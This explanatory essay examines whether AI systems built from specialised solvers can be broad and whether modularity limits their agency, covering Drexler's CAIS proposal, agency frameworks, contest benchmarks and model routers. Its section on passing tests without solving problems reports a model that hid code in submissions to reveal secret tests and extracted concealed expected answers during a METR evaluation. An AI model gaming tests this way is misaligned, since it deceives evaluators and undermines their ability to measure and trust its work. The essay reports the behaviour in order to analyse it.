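# Building broad AI systems from specialised problem solvers, and whether modularity limits their agency

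## What is being combined, and what is in dispute

A composed AI system is a set of connected problem-solving components that together perform tasks none of them performs alone. Phone assistants are a common example. Suppose a traveller in Lisbon asks one for the route from her hotel to the airport, the taxi fare in pounds, and a note to the driver in Portuguese. A route planner takes the two addresses and returns an eight-kilometre route. A calculator works out the fare from that distance, the local tariff and the exchange rate. A translator turns her English note into Portuguese. She sees one assistant that helps with journeys, although none of the components was built for that whole task.

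Eric Drexler (2019) proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that developers could extend this way of building until it covered almost every task people want done. He also argued that the result would not have to behave like a single agent with its own aims, the kind of AI that most earlier writing on AI's dangers focused on. Whether a composed system can be broad and whether it would be less of an agent are separate questions.

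### Solvers and well-defined problems

A solver is a component that takes a defined input and returns an answer to one kind of problem. Drexler calls this a "service", meaning a task performed for a client. The client can be a person or another program, so the client of the calculator that prices the taxi ride is the assistant rather than the traveller.

Solvers work on well-defined problems, which have stated inputs, a stated form of answer, a test of success and a limit on resources. For example, a program that finds the fastest route to the airport takes two addresses and returns a list of roads, anyone can compare the travel time with the alternatives, and the program has a second or two to finish. The request "Make my trip go well" specifies none of these things. Translation fits the definition less neatly than route-finding, because two good translators can disagree about the best sentence,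 so judging success is a matter of degree. Drexler still uses translation as his model of a bounded task, since the system takes in text, produces text and then stops. He adds that translating well might require deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but that this knowledge would not by itself widen the task.

Some solvers are specialists, which developers train or build for a small range of tasks. Others are general models that are working on just one kind of task for the moment. A general model is a single trained model that can perform many kinds of task, and the usual example is a large language model. A solver can therefore have broad knowledge even when its job is narrow.

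Something also has to connect the solvers. A router chooses which solver receives a task. An orchestrator divides a problem, assigns the pieces and assembles the results. A handoff occurs when an intermediate result passes from one solver to another. In the Lisbon request, the route planner passes the distance to the calculator, so if the distance is wrong, the fare will be wrong even if the calculator works perfectly.

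### What "modular" can mean

Modularity is the division of a system into parts that interact only through defined inputs and outputs. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call a system modular to the extent that a person can break it down into interacting parts and understand each one separately. They distinguish flat systems, which have no such structure, from modular ones and from hierarchical ones, whose modules contain simpler modules. Their example is a delivery robot that plans its day at the top level, carries out subtasks such as picking up coffee or moving from the corridor to a laboratory at the level below, and sends signals to its wheels and gripper at the bottom.

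In discussions of AI the word covers at least three different arrangements, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most familiar form of modularity is a set of separate programs. Software engineers split a large job into functions, give each an interface, and hide its inner workings, so that a team can replace a translator, for example, without changing a route planner. Drexler expects the same practice to carry over to very advanced AI.

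Separate parts can also exist inside one neural network. Drexler points to a translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, in which a managing component sends fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts had identical structures and no assigned subjects, but during training they came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning. The experts do divide the labour, but they all sit inside one model and share whatever access it has to the outside world.

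The remaining arrangement separates goals and permissions, so that parts differ in what they are meant to achieve and in what they can see or change. One component might propose a plan while another's job is to find faults in it. An operator can also withhold information at the boundary between parts, so that a component never receives it and cannot pass it on.

None of these guarantees the others. Two programs on different machines can hold the same password and work towards the same objective, while two identical copies of a language model can have opposed jobs and different access. The distinction matters because the two questions depend on different kinds of modularity. Dividing labour, whether between programs or inside a network, might make a composed system capable. Any limit on its agency would have to come mainly from separating goals and permissions, and the number of parts in a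 system is a poor guide to whether those are separate.

Poole and Mackworth list modularity as one of ten dimensions in the design of an agent, and their delivery robot is an agent that is modular at every level. Its modules look ahead over different lengths of time. The one that keeps the robot upright runs indefinitely, while the one that delivers a coffee has nothing to plan for once the coffee arrives. Nothing in the ordinary idea of modularity rules out agency, so the claim that modular structure limits agency needs a further argument.

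### Agency as a matter of degree

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals over time by choosing its own actions with little direction. It does not require consciousness or human-like desires. There is no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", and several research groups have stopped looking for a sharp line between agents and other software. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, instead named four features that raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

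- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

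*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, uses the same four.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the scale with a literature review. A search engine user has to type the queries, open the papers, follow the bibliographies and write up the notes. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, so the user would no longer choose which papers count as relevant. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots run this way, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues count them as autonomous but without agency.

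The Lisbon assistant scores low on most of this because it gives directions and leaves the traveller to act on them. Suppose its makers add a payment service, a memory, and a standing instruction to keep her travel costs down for the year. It now chooses how to save money, spends without asking, and has to weigh today's booking against next month's, even though its route planner, calculator and translator are unchanged.

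Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of agents from computer science and arrived at a different set of four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with what those surroundings are: a simulation, a setting where people carry out its suggestions, or the physical world. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They scored four systems:

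| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based these scores on judgement, not measurement, and describe the efficacy levels as rough guides. Both language models are several generations old. The pattern is still informative, because the car is much narrower than either language model but scores at least as high as both on everything else.

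The two frameworks partly overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity covers most of what Chan and colleagues mean by goal-directedness and long-term planning, while autonomy and efficacy each cover part of what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. The frameworks differ on the factory robot, which has no agency according to Chan and colleagues. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, even a minor effect on the physical world means an efficacy of 3, so the robot has the same efficacy as Claude with tools.

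The larger disagreement is about generality, which is not on Chan and colleagues' list. If agency includes breadth by definition, a composed system becomes more of an agent just by learning to do more things, which counts against the claim that it can be broad without being much of an agent. It seems better to leave generality out of the definition and investigate how breadth and agency are related. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own table supports this, since the car and the chatbot show that the two do not always go together. They also note that not every definition they surveyed explicitly includes generality.

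They also stress that a profile belongs to a system as deployed, and that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. Memory raises goal complexity by letting a system carry out a sequence of actions over time, and better reasoning can raise autonomy. So low scores for the parts of a composed system, each taken alone, are not evidence that the whole would score low.

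### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler set out his proposal, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in a series of documents that circulated between late 2016 and late 2018, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. Many of those researchers had in mind an older picture of how AI would become powerful. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored the dangers at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the version Drexler opposed, a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work, rewrites itself until it far exceeds human ability, and then uses that ability to pursue its own goals in the world.

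Drexler thought this put the improvement in the wrong place. AI gets better through research and development, which consists of loosely connected jobs such as designing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network structures and laying out chips. AI can take over these jobs one at a time. Progress could then become very fast even if each system were a fixed product that its developers had tested before release, and no part of the process rewrote itself. On this account, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection of services, which is general because it includes the service of developing new ones. The collection can produce agents, but nothing in the process depends on them. Drexler presented CAIS partly as a description of how AI development already worked and partly as advice to keep working that way, because he thought it was safer and no less useful.

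### The two claims

Two claims in this proposal need separate tests. The first, about capability, is that solvers for well-defined problems can be combined into a system that performs almost any task. Drexler held a strong form of this claim, intending the "comprehensive" in CAIS to be as broad as the "general" in AGI. Testing it means comparing composed systems with the best single models on the same work, and looking for tasks that none of the solvers covers.

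The agency claim is that modular structure keeps the whole system from acting as one goal-seeking agent. Drexler argued more cautiously that a system of services need not amount to a single agent, and that there is little reason to expect one to become an agent by default. He accepted that people could choose to combine services into a full AGI agent, that dangerous agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Most of the dispute is over whether modularity only makes it possible to avoid building an agent, which would leave safety dependent on builders' choices, or actively works against agency, which would give a composed system some protection even when its builders are careless.

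Either claim could be true without the other. If the capability claim holds and the agency claim fails, someone could connect a planner, a memory and a set of solvers that carry out the planner's steps, and get a system that does nearly everything and pursues a goal for months, although each part finishes its own job in seconds. In the opposite case, composed systems would remain collections of useful tools, with no tendency to act as one agent, but there would always be important work that no arrangement of them could do. Self-driving cars hint that both claims could be false. Drexler himself describes the perception, planning and guidance inside such a car as services to its other components. The car as a whole is narrow, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored it as the most autonomous of the four systems they considered. The counterexample is weak because a car's goals end with the trip and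 people choose the destination, but it does show that a machine divided into services can still do a lot on its own.

The claims are logically independent but related in practice. Some tasks people want done take weeks and involve decisions that nobody specified in advance. A composed system that covers almost everything has to cover those tasks too, and the obvious ways to do so are to give it a memory, a planner and permission to act. Those additions also raise its agency on either of the two scales, so the effort to make the capability claim true may be what most weakens the agency claim.

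## Specialised solvers and the general models that now take their place

Drexler's case for both claims starts with the individual solver. If intensive training for one task leaves a solver unable to do much else, a system composed of such solvers has narrow parts, however broad the whole is. Many AI systems in 2019 were this specialised. Today the "translator" or "code reviewer" inside a composed system is often a large language model that could do the other parts' jobs too.

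### How developers build a solver

To build a solver, developers choose an objective, a method of training or search, a test and a resource limit. The route planner in the Lisbon example needs no training. Its objective is the shortest travel time, and its method is to search a map.

For harder problems, developers usually have to train a neural network. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe how they did this at the chip maker Nvidia. Their target was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory, and the 2025 contest had six problems worth 100 points each. The team started with a small general language model, Nemotron-3-Nano, which scored 130 out of 600 on that contest,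 and turned it into a specialist called Nano-CC:

- They collected 22,000 programming problems, packaged each with its tests and known solutions, and threw out any whose tests gave inconsistent verdicts.
- A larger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions, and the team trained the small model to imitate them. Its score rose to 280.
- Next came reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and a program that won full marks earned a reward of 1 while anything less earned 0. This raised the score only to 291.
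- Finally they added a search procedure, GenCorrect, for use during the contest. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, the procedure submits ten that differ from one another, and the scores guide the next round. Five rounds use up the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. The score reached 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

### Why optimisation should narrow a solver

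Drexler argued that optimising an AI system for one task leaves out abilities the task does not need, much as a race car built for speed cannot carry a busload of passengers. An efficient translation system would not be able to plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use memory and computing time without improving translations. He concluded that stronger optimisation for a bounded task makes a system less dangerous, because it leaves less room for anything else, including plans for world domination. Earlier writers on AI risk had tended to treat stronger optimisation as a source of danger.

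He makes the argument in words, but a simple formula brings out what it depends on. Suppose developers pick the system with the highest value of

*task performance − λ × resources used − μ × unwanted side effects*

where λ and μ are numbers that set how heavily the two costs count. An ability that uses resources without helping the task lowers the total, so the best system lacks it. If λ is zero, nothing removes that ability. And if the ability shares machinery with one that the task needs, removing it also hurts performance, so it can survive even when λ is fairly large.

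Drexler states most of these conditions himself. The objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and developers have to penalise both resource use and off-task effects. He considered these "natural conditions for AI services". The penalties need not match real prices, so developers can keep a system narrow by penalising computation more heavily than the electricity costs. The argument also assumes that developers train each part for its own task, because the narrowing comes from that optimisation.

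### What training leaves behind

Training for one task does sometimes destroy other abilities. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on chemistry questions. When they adjusted all of the model's weights, its scores on the trained tasks rose sharply, but it did much worse on other tests. This only partly supports Drexler, because the training overwrote old skills by accident, and the skills lost this way may not be the ones a developer would want to remove.

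*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) identifies two obstacles to making a strong system narrow. In one experiment, small networks received strings of bits and had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Each of four easy tasks involved four positions, and a hard task combined all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard tasks together, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Of 40 trained on the hard task alone, none had learned it after two billion. Some narrow skills may therefore be practical to learn only through broad training, which also teaches skills nobody asked for.

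The other obstacle is removing those extra skills afterwards. Michaud and his co-authors trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without losing the skill they wanted, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill, though the result varied a lot between networks. When they first trained the networks further with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, they could delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

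That penalty is close to a literal version of Drexler's charge for resources, so the experiment supports his view that narrowing can work when developers deliberately impose such a penalty. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived, and they note that a self-driving car does not need to be trained on a huge body of text before it can drive. But they observe that the most capable systems in any field are now general ones. The best programming models can also answer questions about Roman history and recipes, and most models that developers sell for one field began as general models.

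### One model in several roles

In many composed systems, nobody trains the parts separately. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes each agent by its underlying language model, its instructions and its tools, and reports that most multi-agent systems use the same model for every agent. The "reviewer" and the "programmer" are then the same network with different instructions. The researchers had one model play all the roles in turn within a single conversation, and it performed about as well as the separate agents. The model behind each agent could therefore do more than that agent's role required.

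Instructions change what a model usually does but do not remove its abilities. A general model told to translate can still plan a journey if it is later asked to and complies. Taking away its tools limits it more firmly, because without access to a booking site it cannot book a flight, though it could still work out which one to take.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, argues against paying for all this unused ability but gives some of the reasons builders do. A company that serves one general model to many customers can keep its machines busy, whereas a machine that serves one specialist is harder to use fully. A builder who runs specialists also has to pay for the set-up and for staff to maintain them. So Drexler can be right that developers count costs but wrong in his conclusion. The cost of the general model's extra knowledge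 is spread over all its users, and one builder's share may be less than the cost of training a replacement.

The position paper expects the balance to shift towards small models, meaning those that can run on an ordinary consumer device (in 2025, mostly models with fewer than 10 billion parameters). It estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Most requests inside an agent are repetitive, and builders already spend a lot of effort writing instructions that confine a general model to a small part of what it can do. The paper suggests recording these requests, sorting them into recurring types, and training a small model on each type, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples should be enough. Each part would then have its own training again, as Drexler's argument requires.

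The researchers estimated the share of requests that specialised small models could reliably handle in three open-source agents: about 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They judged this from the kinds of request each agent makes, but did not replace the models and measure the results.

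The position paper left planning, difficult debugging and recovery from unexpected errors to large models, and these requests matter more here than the percentages. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases. If builders follow this advice, the routine parts of a composed system will become narrower, while the part that decides what to do next, which matters most for agency, will stay general. The position paper also describes an alternative in which ordinary program code directs the work and every language model is a specialist, but someone must write down the sequence of steps in advance.

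### Contests between specialists and generalists

Programming contests allow unusually direct comparisons between specialised and general models, because the problems are precise and a computer can mark the answers. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a specialist, o1-ioi, with a newer general model. Engineers built o1-ioi from o1, a general model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it extra training on programming and designed a procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. They split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. They then grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

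Specialising raised o1's rating on CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers, from 1673 to 1807 with the extra training and to 2214 with the full procedure. OpenAI then tested o3, a newer model that had more reinforcement learning but no procedure designed for contests, and it reached 2724. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi had scored 213 points. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. The engineers gave o3 each problem whole, collected about 1,000 answers, and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned to check its fast programs by writing slow, simple ones and comparing the outputs, which resembled part of the hand-built procedure.

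The contest was unequal because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and the version of o3 that took the IOI test had seen more recent data. OpenAI showed that a newer generalist beat an older specialist, though that specialist had easily beaten the generalist it was built from.

In 2026 Nvidia returned to specialists and hand-designed search. Ficek and colleagues trained a much larger model, Ultra-CC, on programming problems and ran it with GenCorrect during the 2026 IOI, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 high-end processors. Because time was short, the team compressed the model to produce text 3.7 times as fast, although this made each attempt less accurate.

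The search procedure was responsible for much of that score. Ficek and colleagues also gave a range of models the 2025 problems with only a single attempt at each, which makes it easier to see what specialised training added:

| Model | Specialised for contests | Share of IOI 2025 points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | No | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | No | 45.5% |
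| Ultra-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 50.7% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by GLM-5.2 | Yes | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 56.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 66.0% |

Each specialist beat the model it came from. Nano-CC also beat Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters at any moment, so specialising is a good way to get more from a small model. But none of the specialists matched the general model that had written its training examples. On another set of programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro, Nano-CC narrowly beat its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 71.6% to 69.5%. But on the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the two specialists trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's examples again scored lower than their teacher, with 51.0% for Nano-CC and 57.4% for Ultra-CC against 65.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

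The 2026 result also does not show that specialised training was necessary. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems by putting a hand-designed search around gpt-oss-120b, a general model. A stronger general model with GenCorrect might have matched Ultra-CC.

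The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted something like this in his 2019 response to Drexler's report. He thought that services would arrive first, because structured systems work with less computing power, but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. His evidence was that in computer vision and language processing, single networks that learned the whole job had already overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. He later gave a more careful version, in which builders would use structured systems for the hardest tasks of the day, then use them for harder ones as single systems gradually took over the earlier tasks.

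The contest results fit the later version of Shah's prediction well. Engineers built a search around o1, but o3 did better without it. A new search around stronger models then beat every human contestant. GenCorrect lets the model choose which subtasks to work on, whereas the engineers of o1-ioi had divided up the problems themselves. Still, these contests compare one solver with another, while Shah's prediction compared a single agent with a collection of services. They also come from a field with clear problems and automatic marking, where a specialist should have its best chance.

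### Specialists as ingredients

Developers increasingly train specialist models solely to combine them into one general model. *Open-MOPD* (2026) explains that they do this because reinforcement learning in one field produces a strong specialist, but the people who deploy models usually need one that handles every field.

One way to combine specialist models is to merge their weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) explains that developers start with a shared base model with weights θ₀ and train a copy for each field. If the copy for field *i* ends up with weights θᵢ, training has changed the weights by τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. In the simplest merge, the general model has weights θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …, where each α sets how much of a specialist's change to include. Another method, distillation, keeps the specialists as teachers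 that correct a general student model's answers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses both methods, first merging five specialists in areas such as scientific reasoning and reading documents, then having them teach the merged model.

Training specialists and then merging them can produce a better generalist than training one model on every field. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compared the two approaches using the same training budget, 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model merged from four specialists, each trained on 5 billion tokens, did better than a single student trained on a mixture of all the fields. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a merged model kept most of its specialists' gains in mathematics and programming, and was more accurate on average than either specialist. Beating them on average is fairly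 easy, because each specialist had trained for only part of the test.

Drexler was right, then, that dividing up the work helps developers build capable AI. But the division can end before anyone uses the product, leaving users with one model that has all the specialists' abilities. A builder may then put that model into a role that needs only one of those abilities.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

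A well-defined problem comes with a test of success, and a solver can sometimes pass the test without solving the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

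The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It once hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and another time extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

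Cheating can be hard to distinguish from good technique. GenCorrect also learns from its interim submissions, which the IOI allows because contestants can see their scores and try again. The score alone doesn't show whether a solver used permitted feedback or a leak, so someone has to write the rule and notice when a solver breaks it. Even the 11.3-hour figure assumes that METR caught all the cheating, since any exploit it missed would have counted as a success.

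This also exposes a weakness in Drexler's narrowing argument. The person who sets a programming task would consider skill at breaking into the marking software off-task. But if that skill raises the score, optimising for the score will preserve or strengthen it, however narrow the task. Specialising the solver would not remove the problem, because finding flaws in software is close to what a good programmer has to do. Drexler's penalty for unwanted side effects could discourage such exploits, but only if developers can detect them.

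## Matching each task to a solver

A builder with a set of solvers also needs a router, which assigns each request to one of them. Routing is easy for the Lisbon assistant because a request for directions is clearly different from a request for a translation. It is much harder when a dozen language models could all attempt the same question but only some would answer it correctly.

### From a request to an answer

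A router usually starts by turning the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Solvers can have embeddings too, and Drexler suggested training the two kinds together so that each task's embedding is close to those of the solvers that do it well. The task's embedding would reflect its subject, the kind of output it calls for, and conditions such as how quickly the client needs an answer.

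The most common measure of closeness in neural networks is cosine similarity. For a task *t* and a solver *s* it is

*cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)*

where *t · s* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |*t*| is the length of *t* as an arrow in space. A value of 1 means that the two arrows point the same way. Two random arrows in a space with many dimensions nearly always score close to 0, so a value well above 0 is a sign of a real match.

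Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, which stand for language, arithmetic and geography. The translator is (1, 0, 0), the calculator (0, 1, 0) and the route planner (0, 0, 1). The traveller asks what a taxi to the airport will cost in pounds, and her request has the embedding (0, 4, 3). Its similarity is 0.8 to the calculator, 0.6 to the route planner and 0 to the translator. A router that picks only the best match sends the request to the calculator, which cannot find the distance.

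Closeness is only a stand-in for what the builder wants, which is a correct answer. Many routers try to predict that directly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe a router as a predictor, which estimates the probability *p* that a given model will answer correctly, followed by a selector, which picks the model with the highest value of

*(1 − λ) × p − λ × c*

where *c* is the cost of using the model and λ sets how much cost matters. One simple way to estimate *p* is to look up the past questions most similar to the new one and check which models got those right.

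A router can also choose several solvers and combine their outputs. The translation network that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017, which Drexler used as an example of divided labour, did this inside a single model. A small gating network multiplies the input *x* by a table of learned weights to give every expert a score. It keeps the *k* highest scores, ignores the other experts, and turns the scores it kept into shares that add up to 1:

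*output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … , with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over the k chosen experts)*

Here *Eᵢ(x)* is the output of expert *i* and *sᵢ* is its score. If the two best experts score 2 and 1, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The gate and the experts learn together, so each expert adapts to the fragments it receives, whereas a router that chooses between finished models doesn't change them.

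A network can add up shares of its experts' outputs because those outputs are lists of numbers, but two written translations can't be averaged. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) lists several alternatives for an open-source language-model router. The router can try a cheap model first and move to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. It can weight the answers of several models by the models' ratings, or have one model judge the others' answers before a final model writes the reply. The last method adds calls to general models, which creates more chances for error.

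### Tiles and gaps

Drexler used the same geometry to explain how narrow solvers could cover a broad range of work. He pictured every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each solver as a tile covering the tasks it can do. Broader solvers are larger tiles, but many small tiles can cover as much of the space as a few large ones.

Some tasks will have no solver yet. For these, Drexler proposed a layer of solvers that build other solvers. If a request arrives to read handwritten tram timetables and no tile covers it, a system that specialises in training image readers could collect examples and produce one. He treated such a system as a large tile that is slow and expensive the first time anyone uses it, because the new solver needs data and computing time. Later requests of the same kind go straight to the finished solver. He also proposed a deeper layer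 of AI research services that could search for new network designs and training methods when the ordinary ways of building a solver failed. Those services would themselves delegate to narrower ones. Whether complete coverage would count as general intelligence is a separate question from whether a router could find the right tile for each task.

Drexler thought it could, and much of his evidence concerned scale. By 2017 an algorithm running on one processor could find 100 close neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba was using it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. He added that the tile picture might be a good way to think about coverage even if embeddings proved a poor way to implement it.

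Looking up which solver covers a task takes little computation, but establishing the limits of what each solver can do is harder. When most of the solvers are general language models, their abilities overlap almost completely, and the router has to work out which of several plausible models will succeed on a particular question.

### How often a router has to be right

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the router. Suppose each specialist answers 90% of questions correctly on its own type of task and 40% on any other type, while a generalist gets 75% on every type. If the router picks the right specialist with probability *r*, the specialists together score

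*0.9r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.5r*

The specialists beat the generalist only if *r*, the fraction of tasks the router sends to the right specialist, is above 0.7. With a perfect router, the specialists would score 0.90. With a router that is right 60% of the time, they score 0.70, and the builder would do better to use the generalist for everything.

More generally, if specialists score *a* on their own type and *b* elsewhere, and the generalist scores *g*, the router has to be right more often than *(g − b) / (a − b)* to beat the generalist. This threshold rises as general models improve. If next year's generalist scores 0.85 and the specialists have not changed, the router has to be right more than 90% of the time. If the solvers are themselves general models, each scoring 0.8 on its best type and 0.7 on the rest, the router has to be right only more than half the time to beat a generalist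 at 0.75, but even a perfect router gains just five points.

A builder can reduce the risk by keeping the generalist in the pool and using a specialist only when the router is at least 70% confident of the match. This system does no worse than the generalist on average, as long as the router's confidence is accurate.

*Zoom Consistency* (2026) examines two models that had to find items on computer screens. Both were right on 883 of 1,581 tests and both were wrong on 236. Only the specialist, the stronger model, was right on 383, and only the generalist was right on 79. Choosing the right model every time would raise accuracy from the specialist's 80.1% to 85.1%. But a router gains only by switching to the generalist on one of the 79 tests, and it loses by switching on any of the 383. To beat the specialist alone, it must therefore be correct in more than half of the switches it makes on these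 462 tests, although the generalist is right on only 17% of the 462.

### Choosing before the work starts

Two research groups have compared many routers under the same conditions. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 sets of questions with 33 models. In the tests with leading commercial and open models, the best single model was OpenAI's GPT-5. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several routers did not beat it. The commercial service OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, which the researchers could not change.

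Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five collections of questions and found that the top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the simplest methods, looking up similar past questions, came first or second on every collection. But even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one.

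Lu and colleagues think this happens because routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. That works when most models can answer a question, but it fails when only a few can, since those few often don't have the best average scores. On RouterBench, one of the five collections, such questions were 13% of the total but accounted for 64% of the distance to the oracle. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a test of 20 small models. When three or fewer of them had the right answer, two of the leading routers chose one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

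Lu and colleagues gave eight routers up to ten times as many training examples, larger networks for reading the questions, and more thorough training. Together, these changes raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. The question alone may not contain enough information to show which model will answer it incorrectly.

Routers do much better at telling broad types of task apart. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, had fourteen recent models answer 294 questions twice, covering seven types of task in three languages. Counting only answers that were right both times, the best single model missed 29 questions that some other model got right. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task recovered 21 of them. Lee's final table, which also took cost into account, got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69.

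This is encouraging for Drexler's tiles, because a lookup table with seven entries is about as simple as a map of task space can be. But Lee built the table and scored it on the same 294 questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may have captured quirks of the source as well as the type. Between two supposedly identical runs, 5.37% of the individual results changed, so a small advantage for any router is hard to trust.

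Chance can inflate the measured gap to the oracle. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained the same model five times from different random starting points. An oracle choosing among the five appeared to have an advantage of 0.113, but chance variation could account for 0.096 of it, because picking the best of several noisy scores tends to favour whichever model got lucky. Lu and colleagues checked for this by sampling ten answers from each model instead of one, and about 93% of their gap remained. The two results are consistent if separately developed models really differ on individual questions while near-copies of one model hardly do. Even real differences may be hard for a router to use. When Cakiroglu and colleagues set up a pool whose specialisation was real and predictable, their router recovered about half of the oracle's advantage.

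### Choosing as the work goes on

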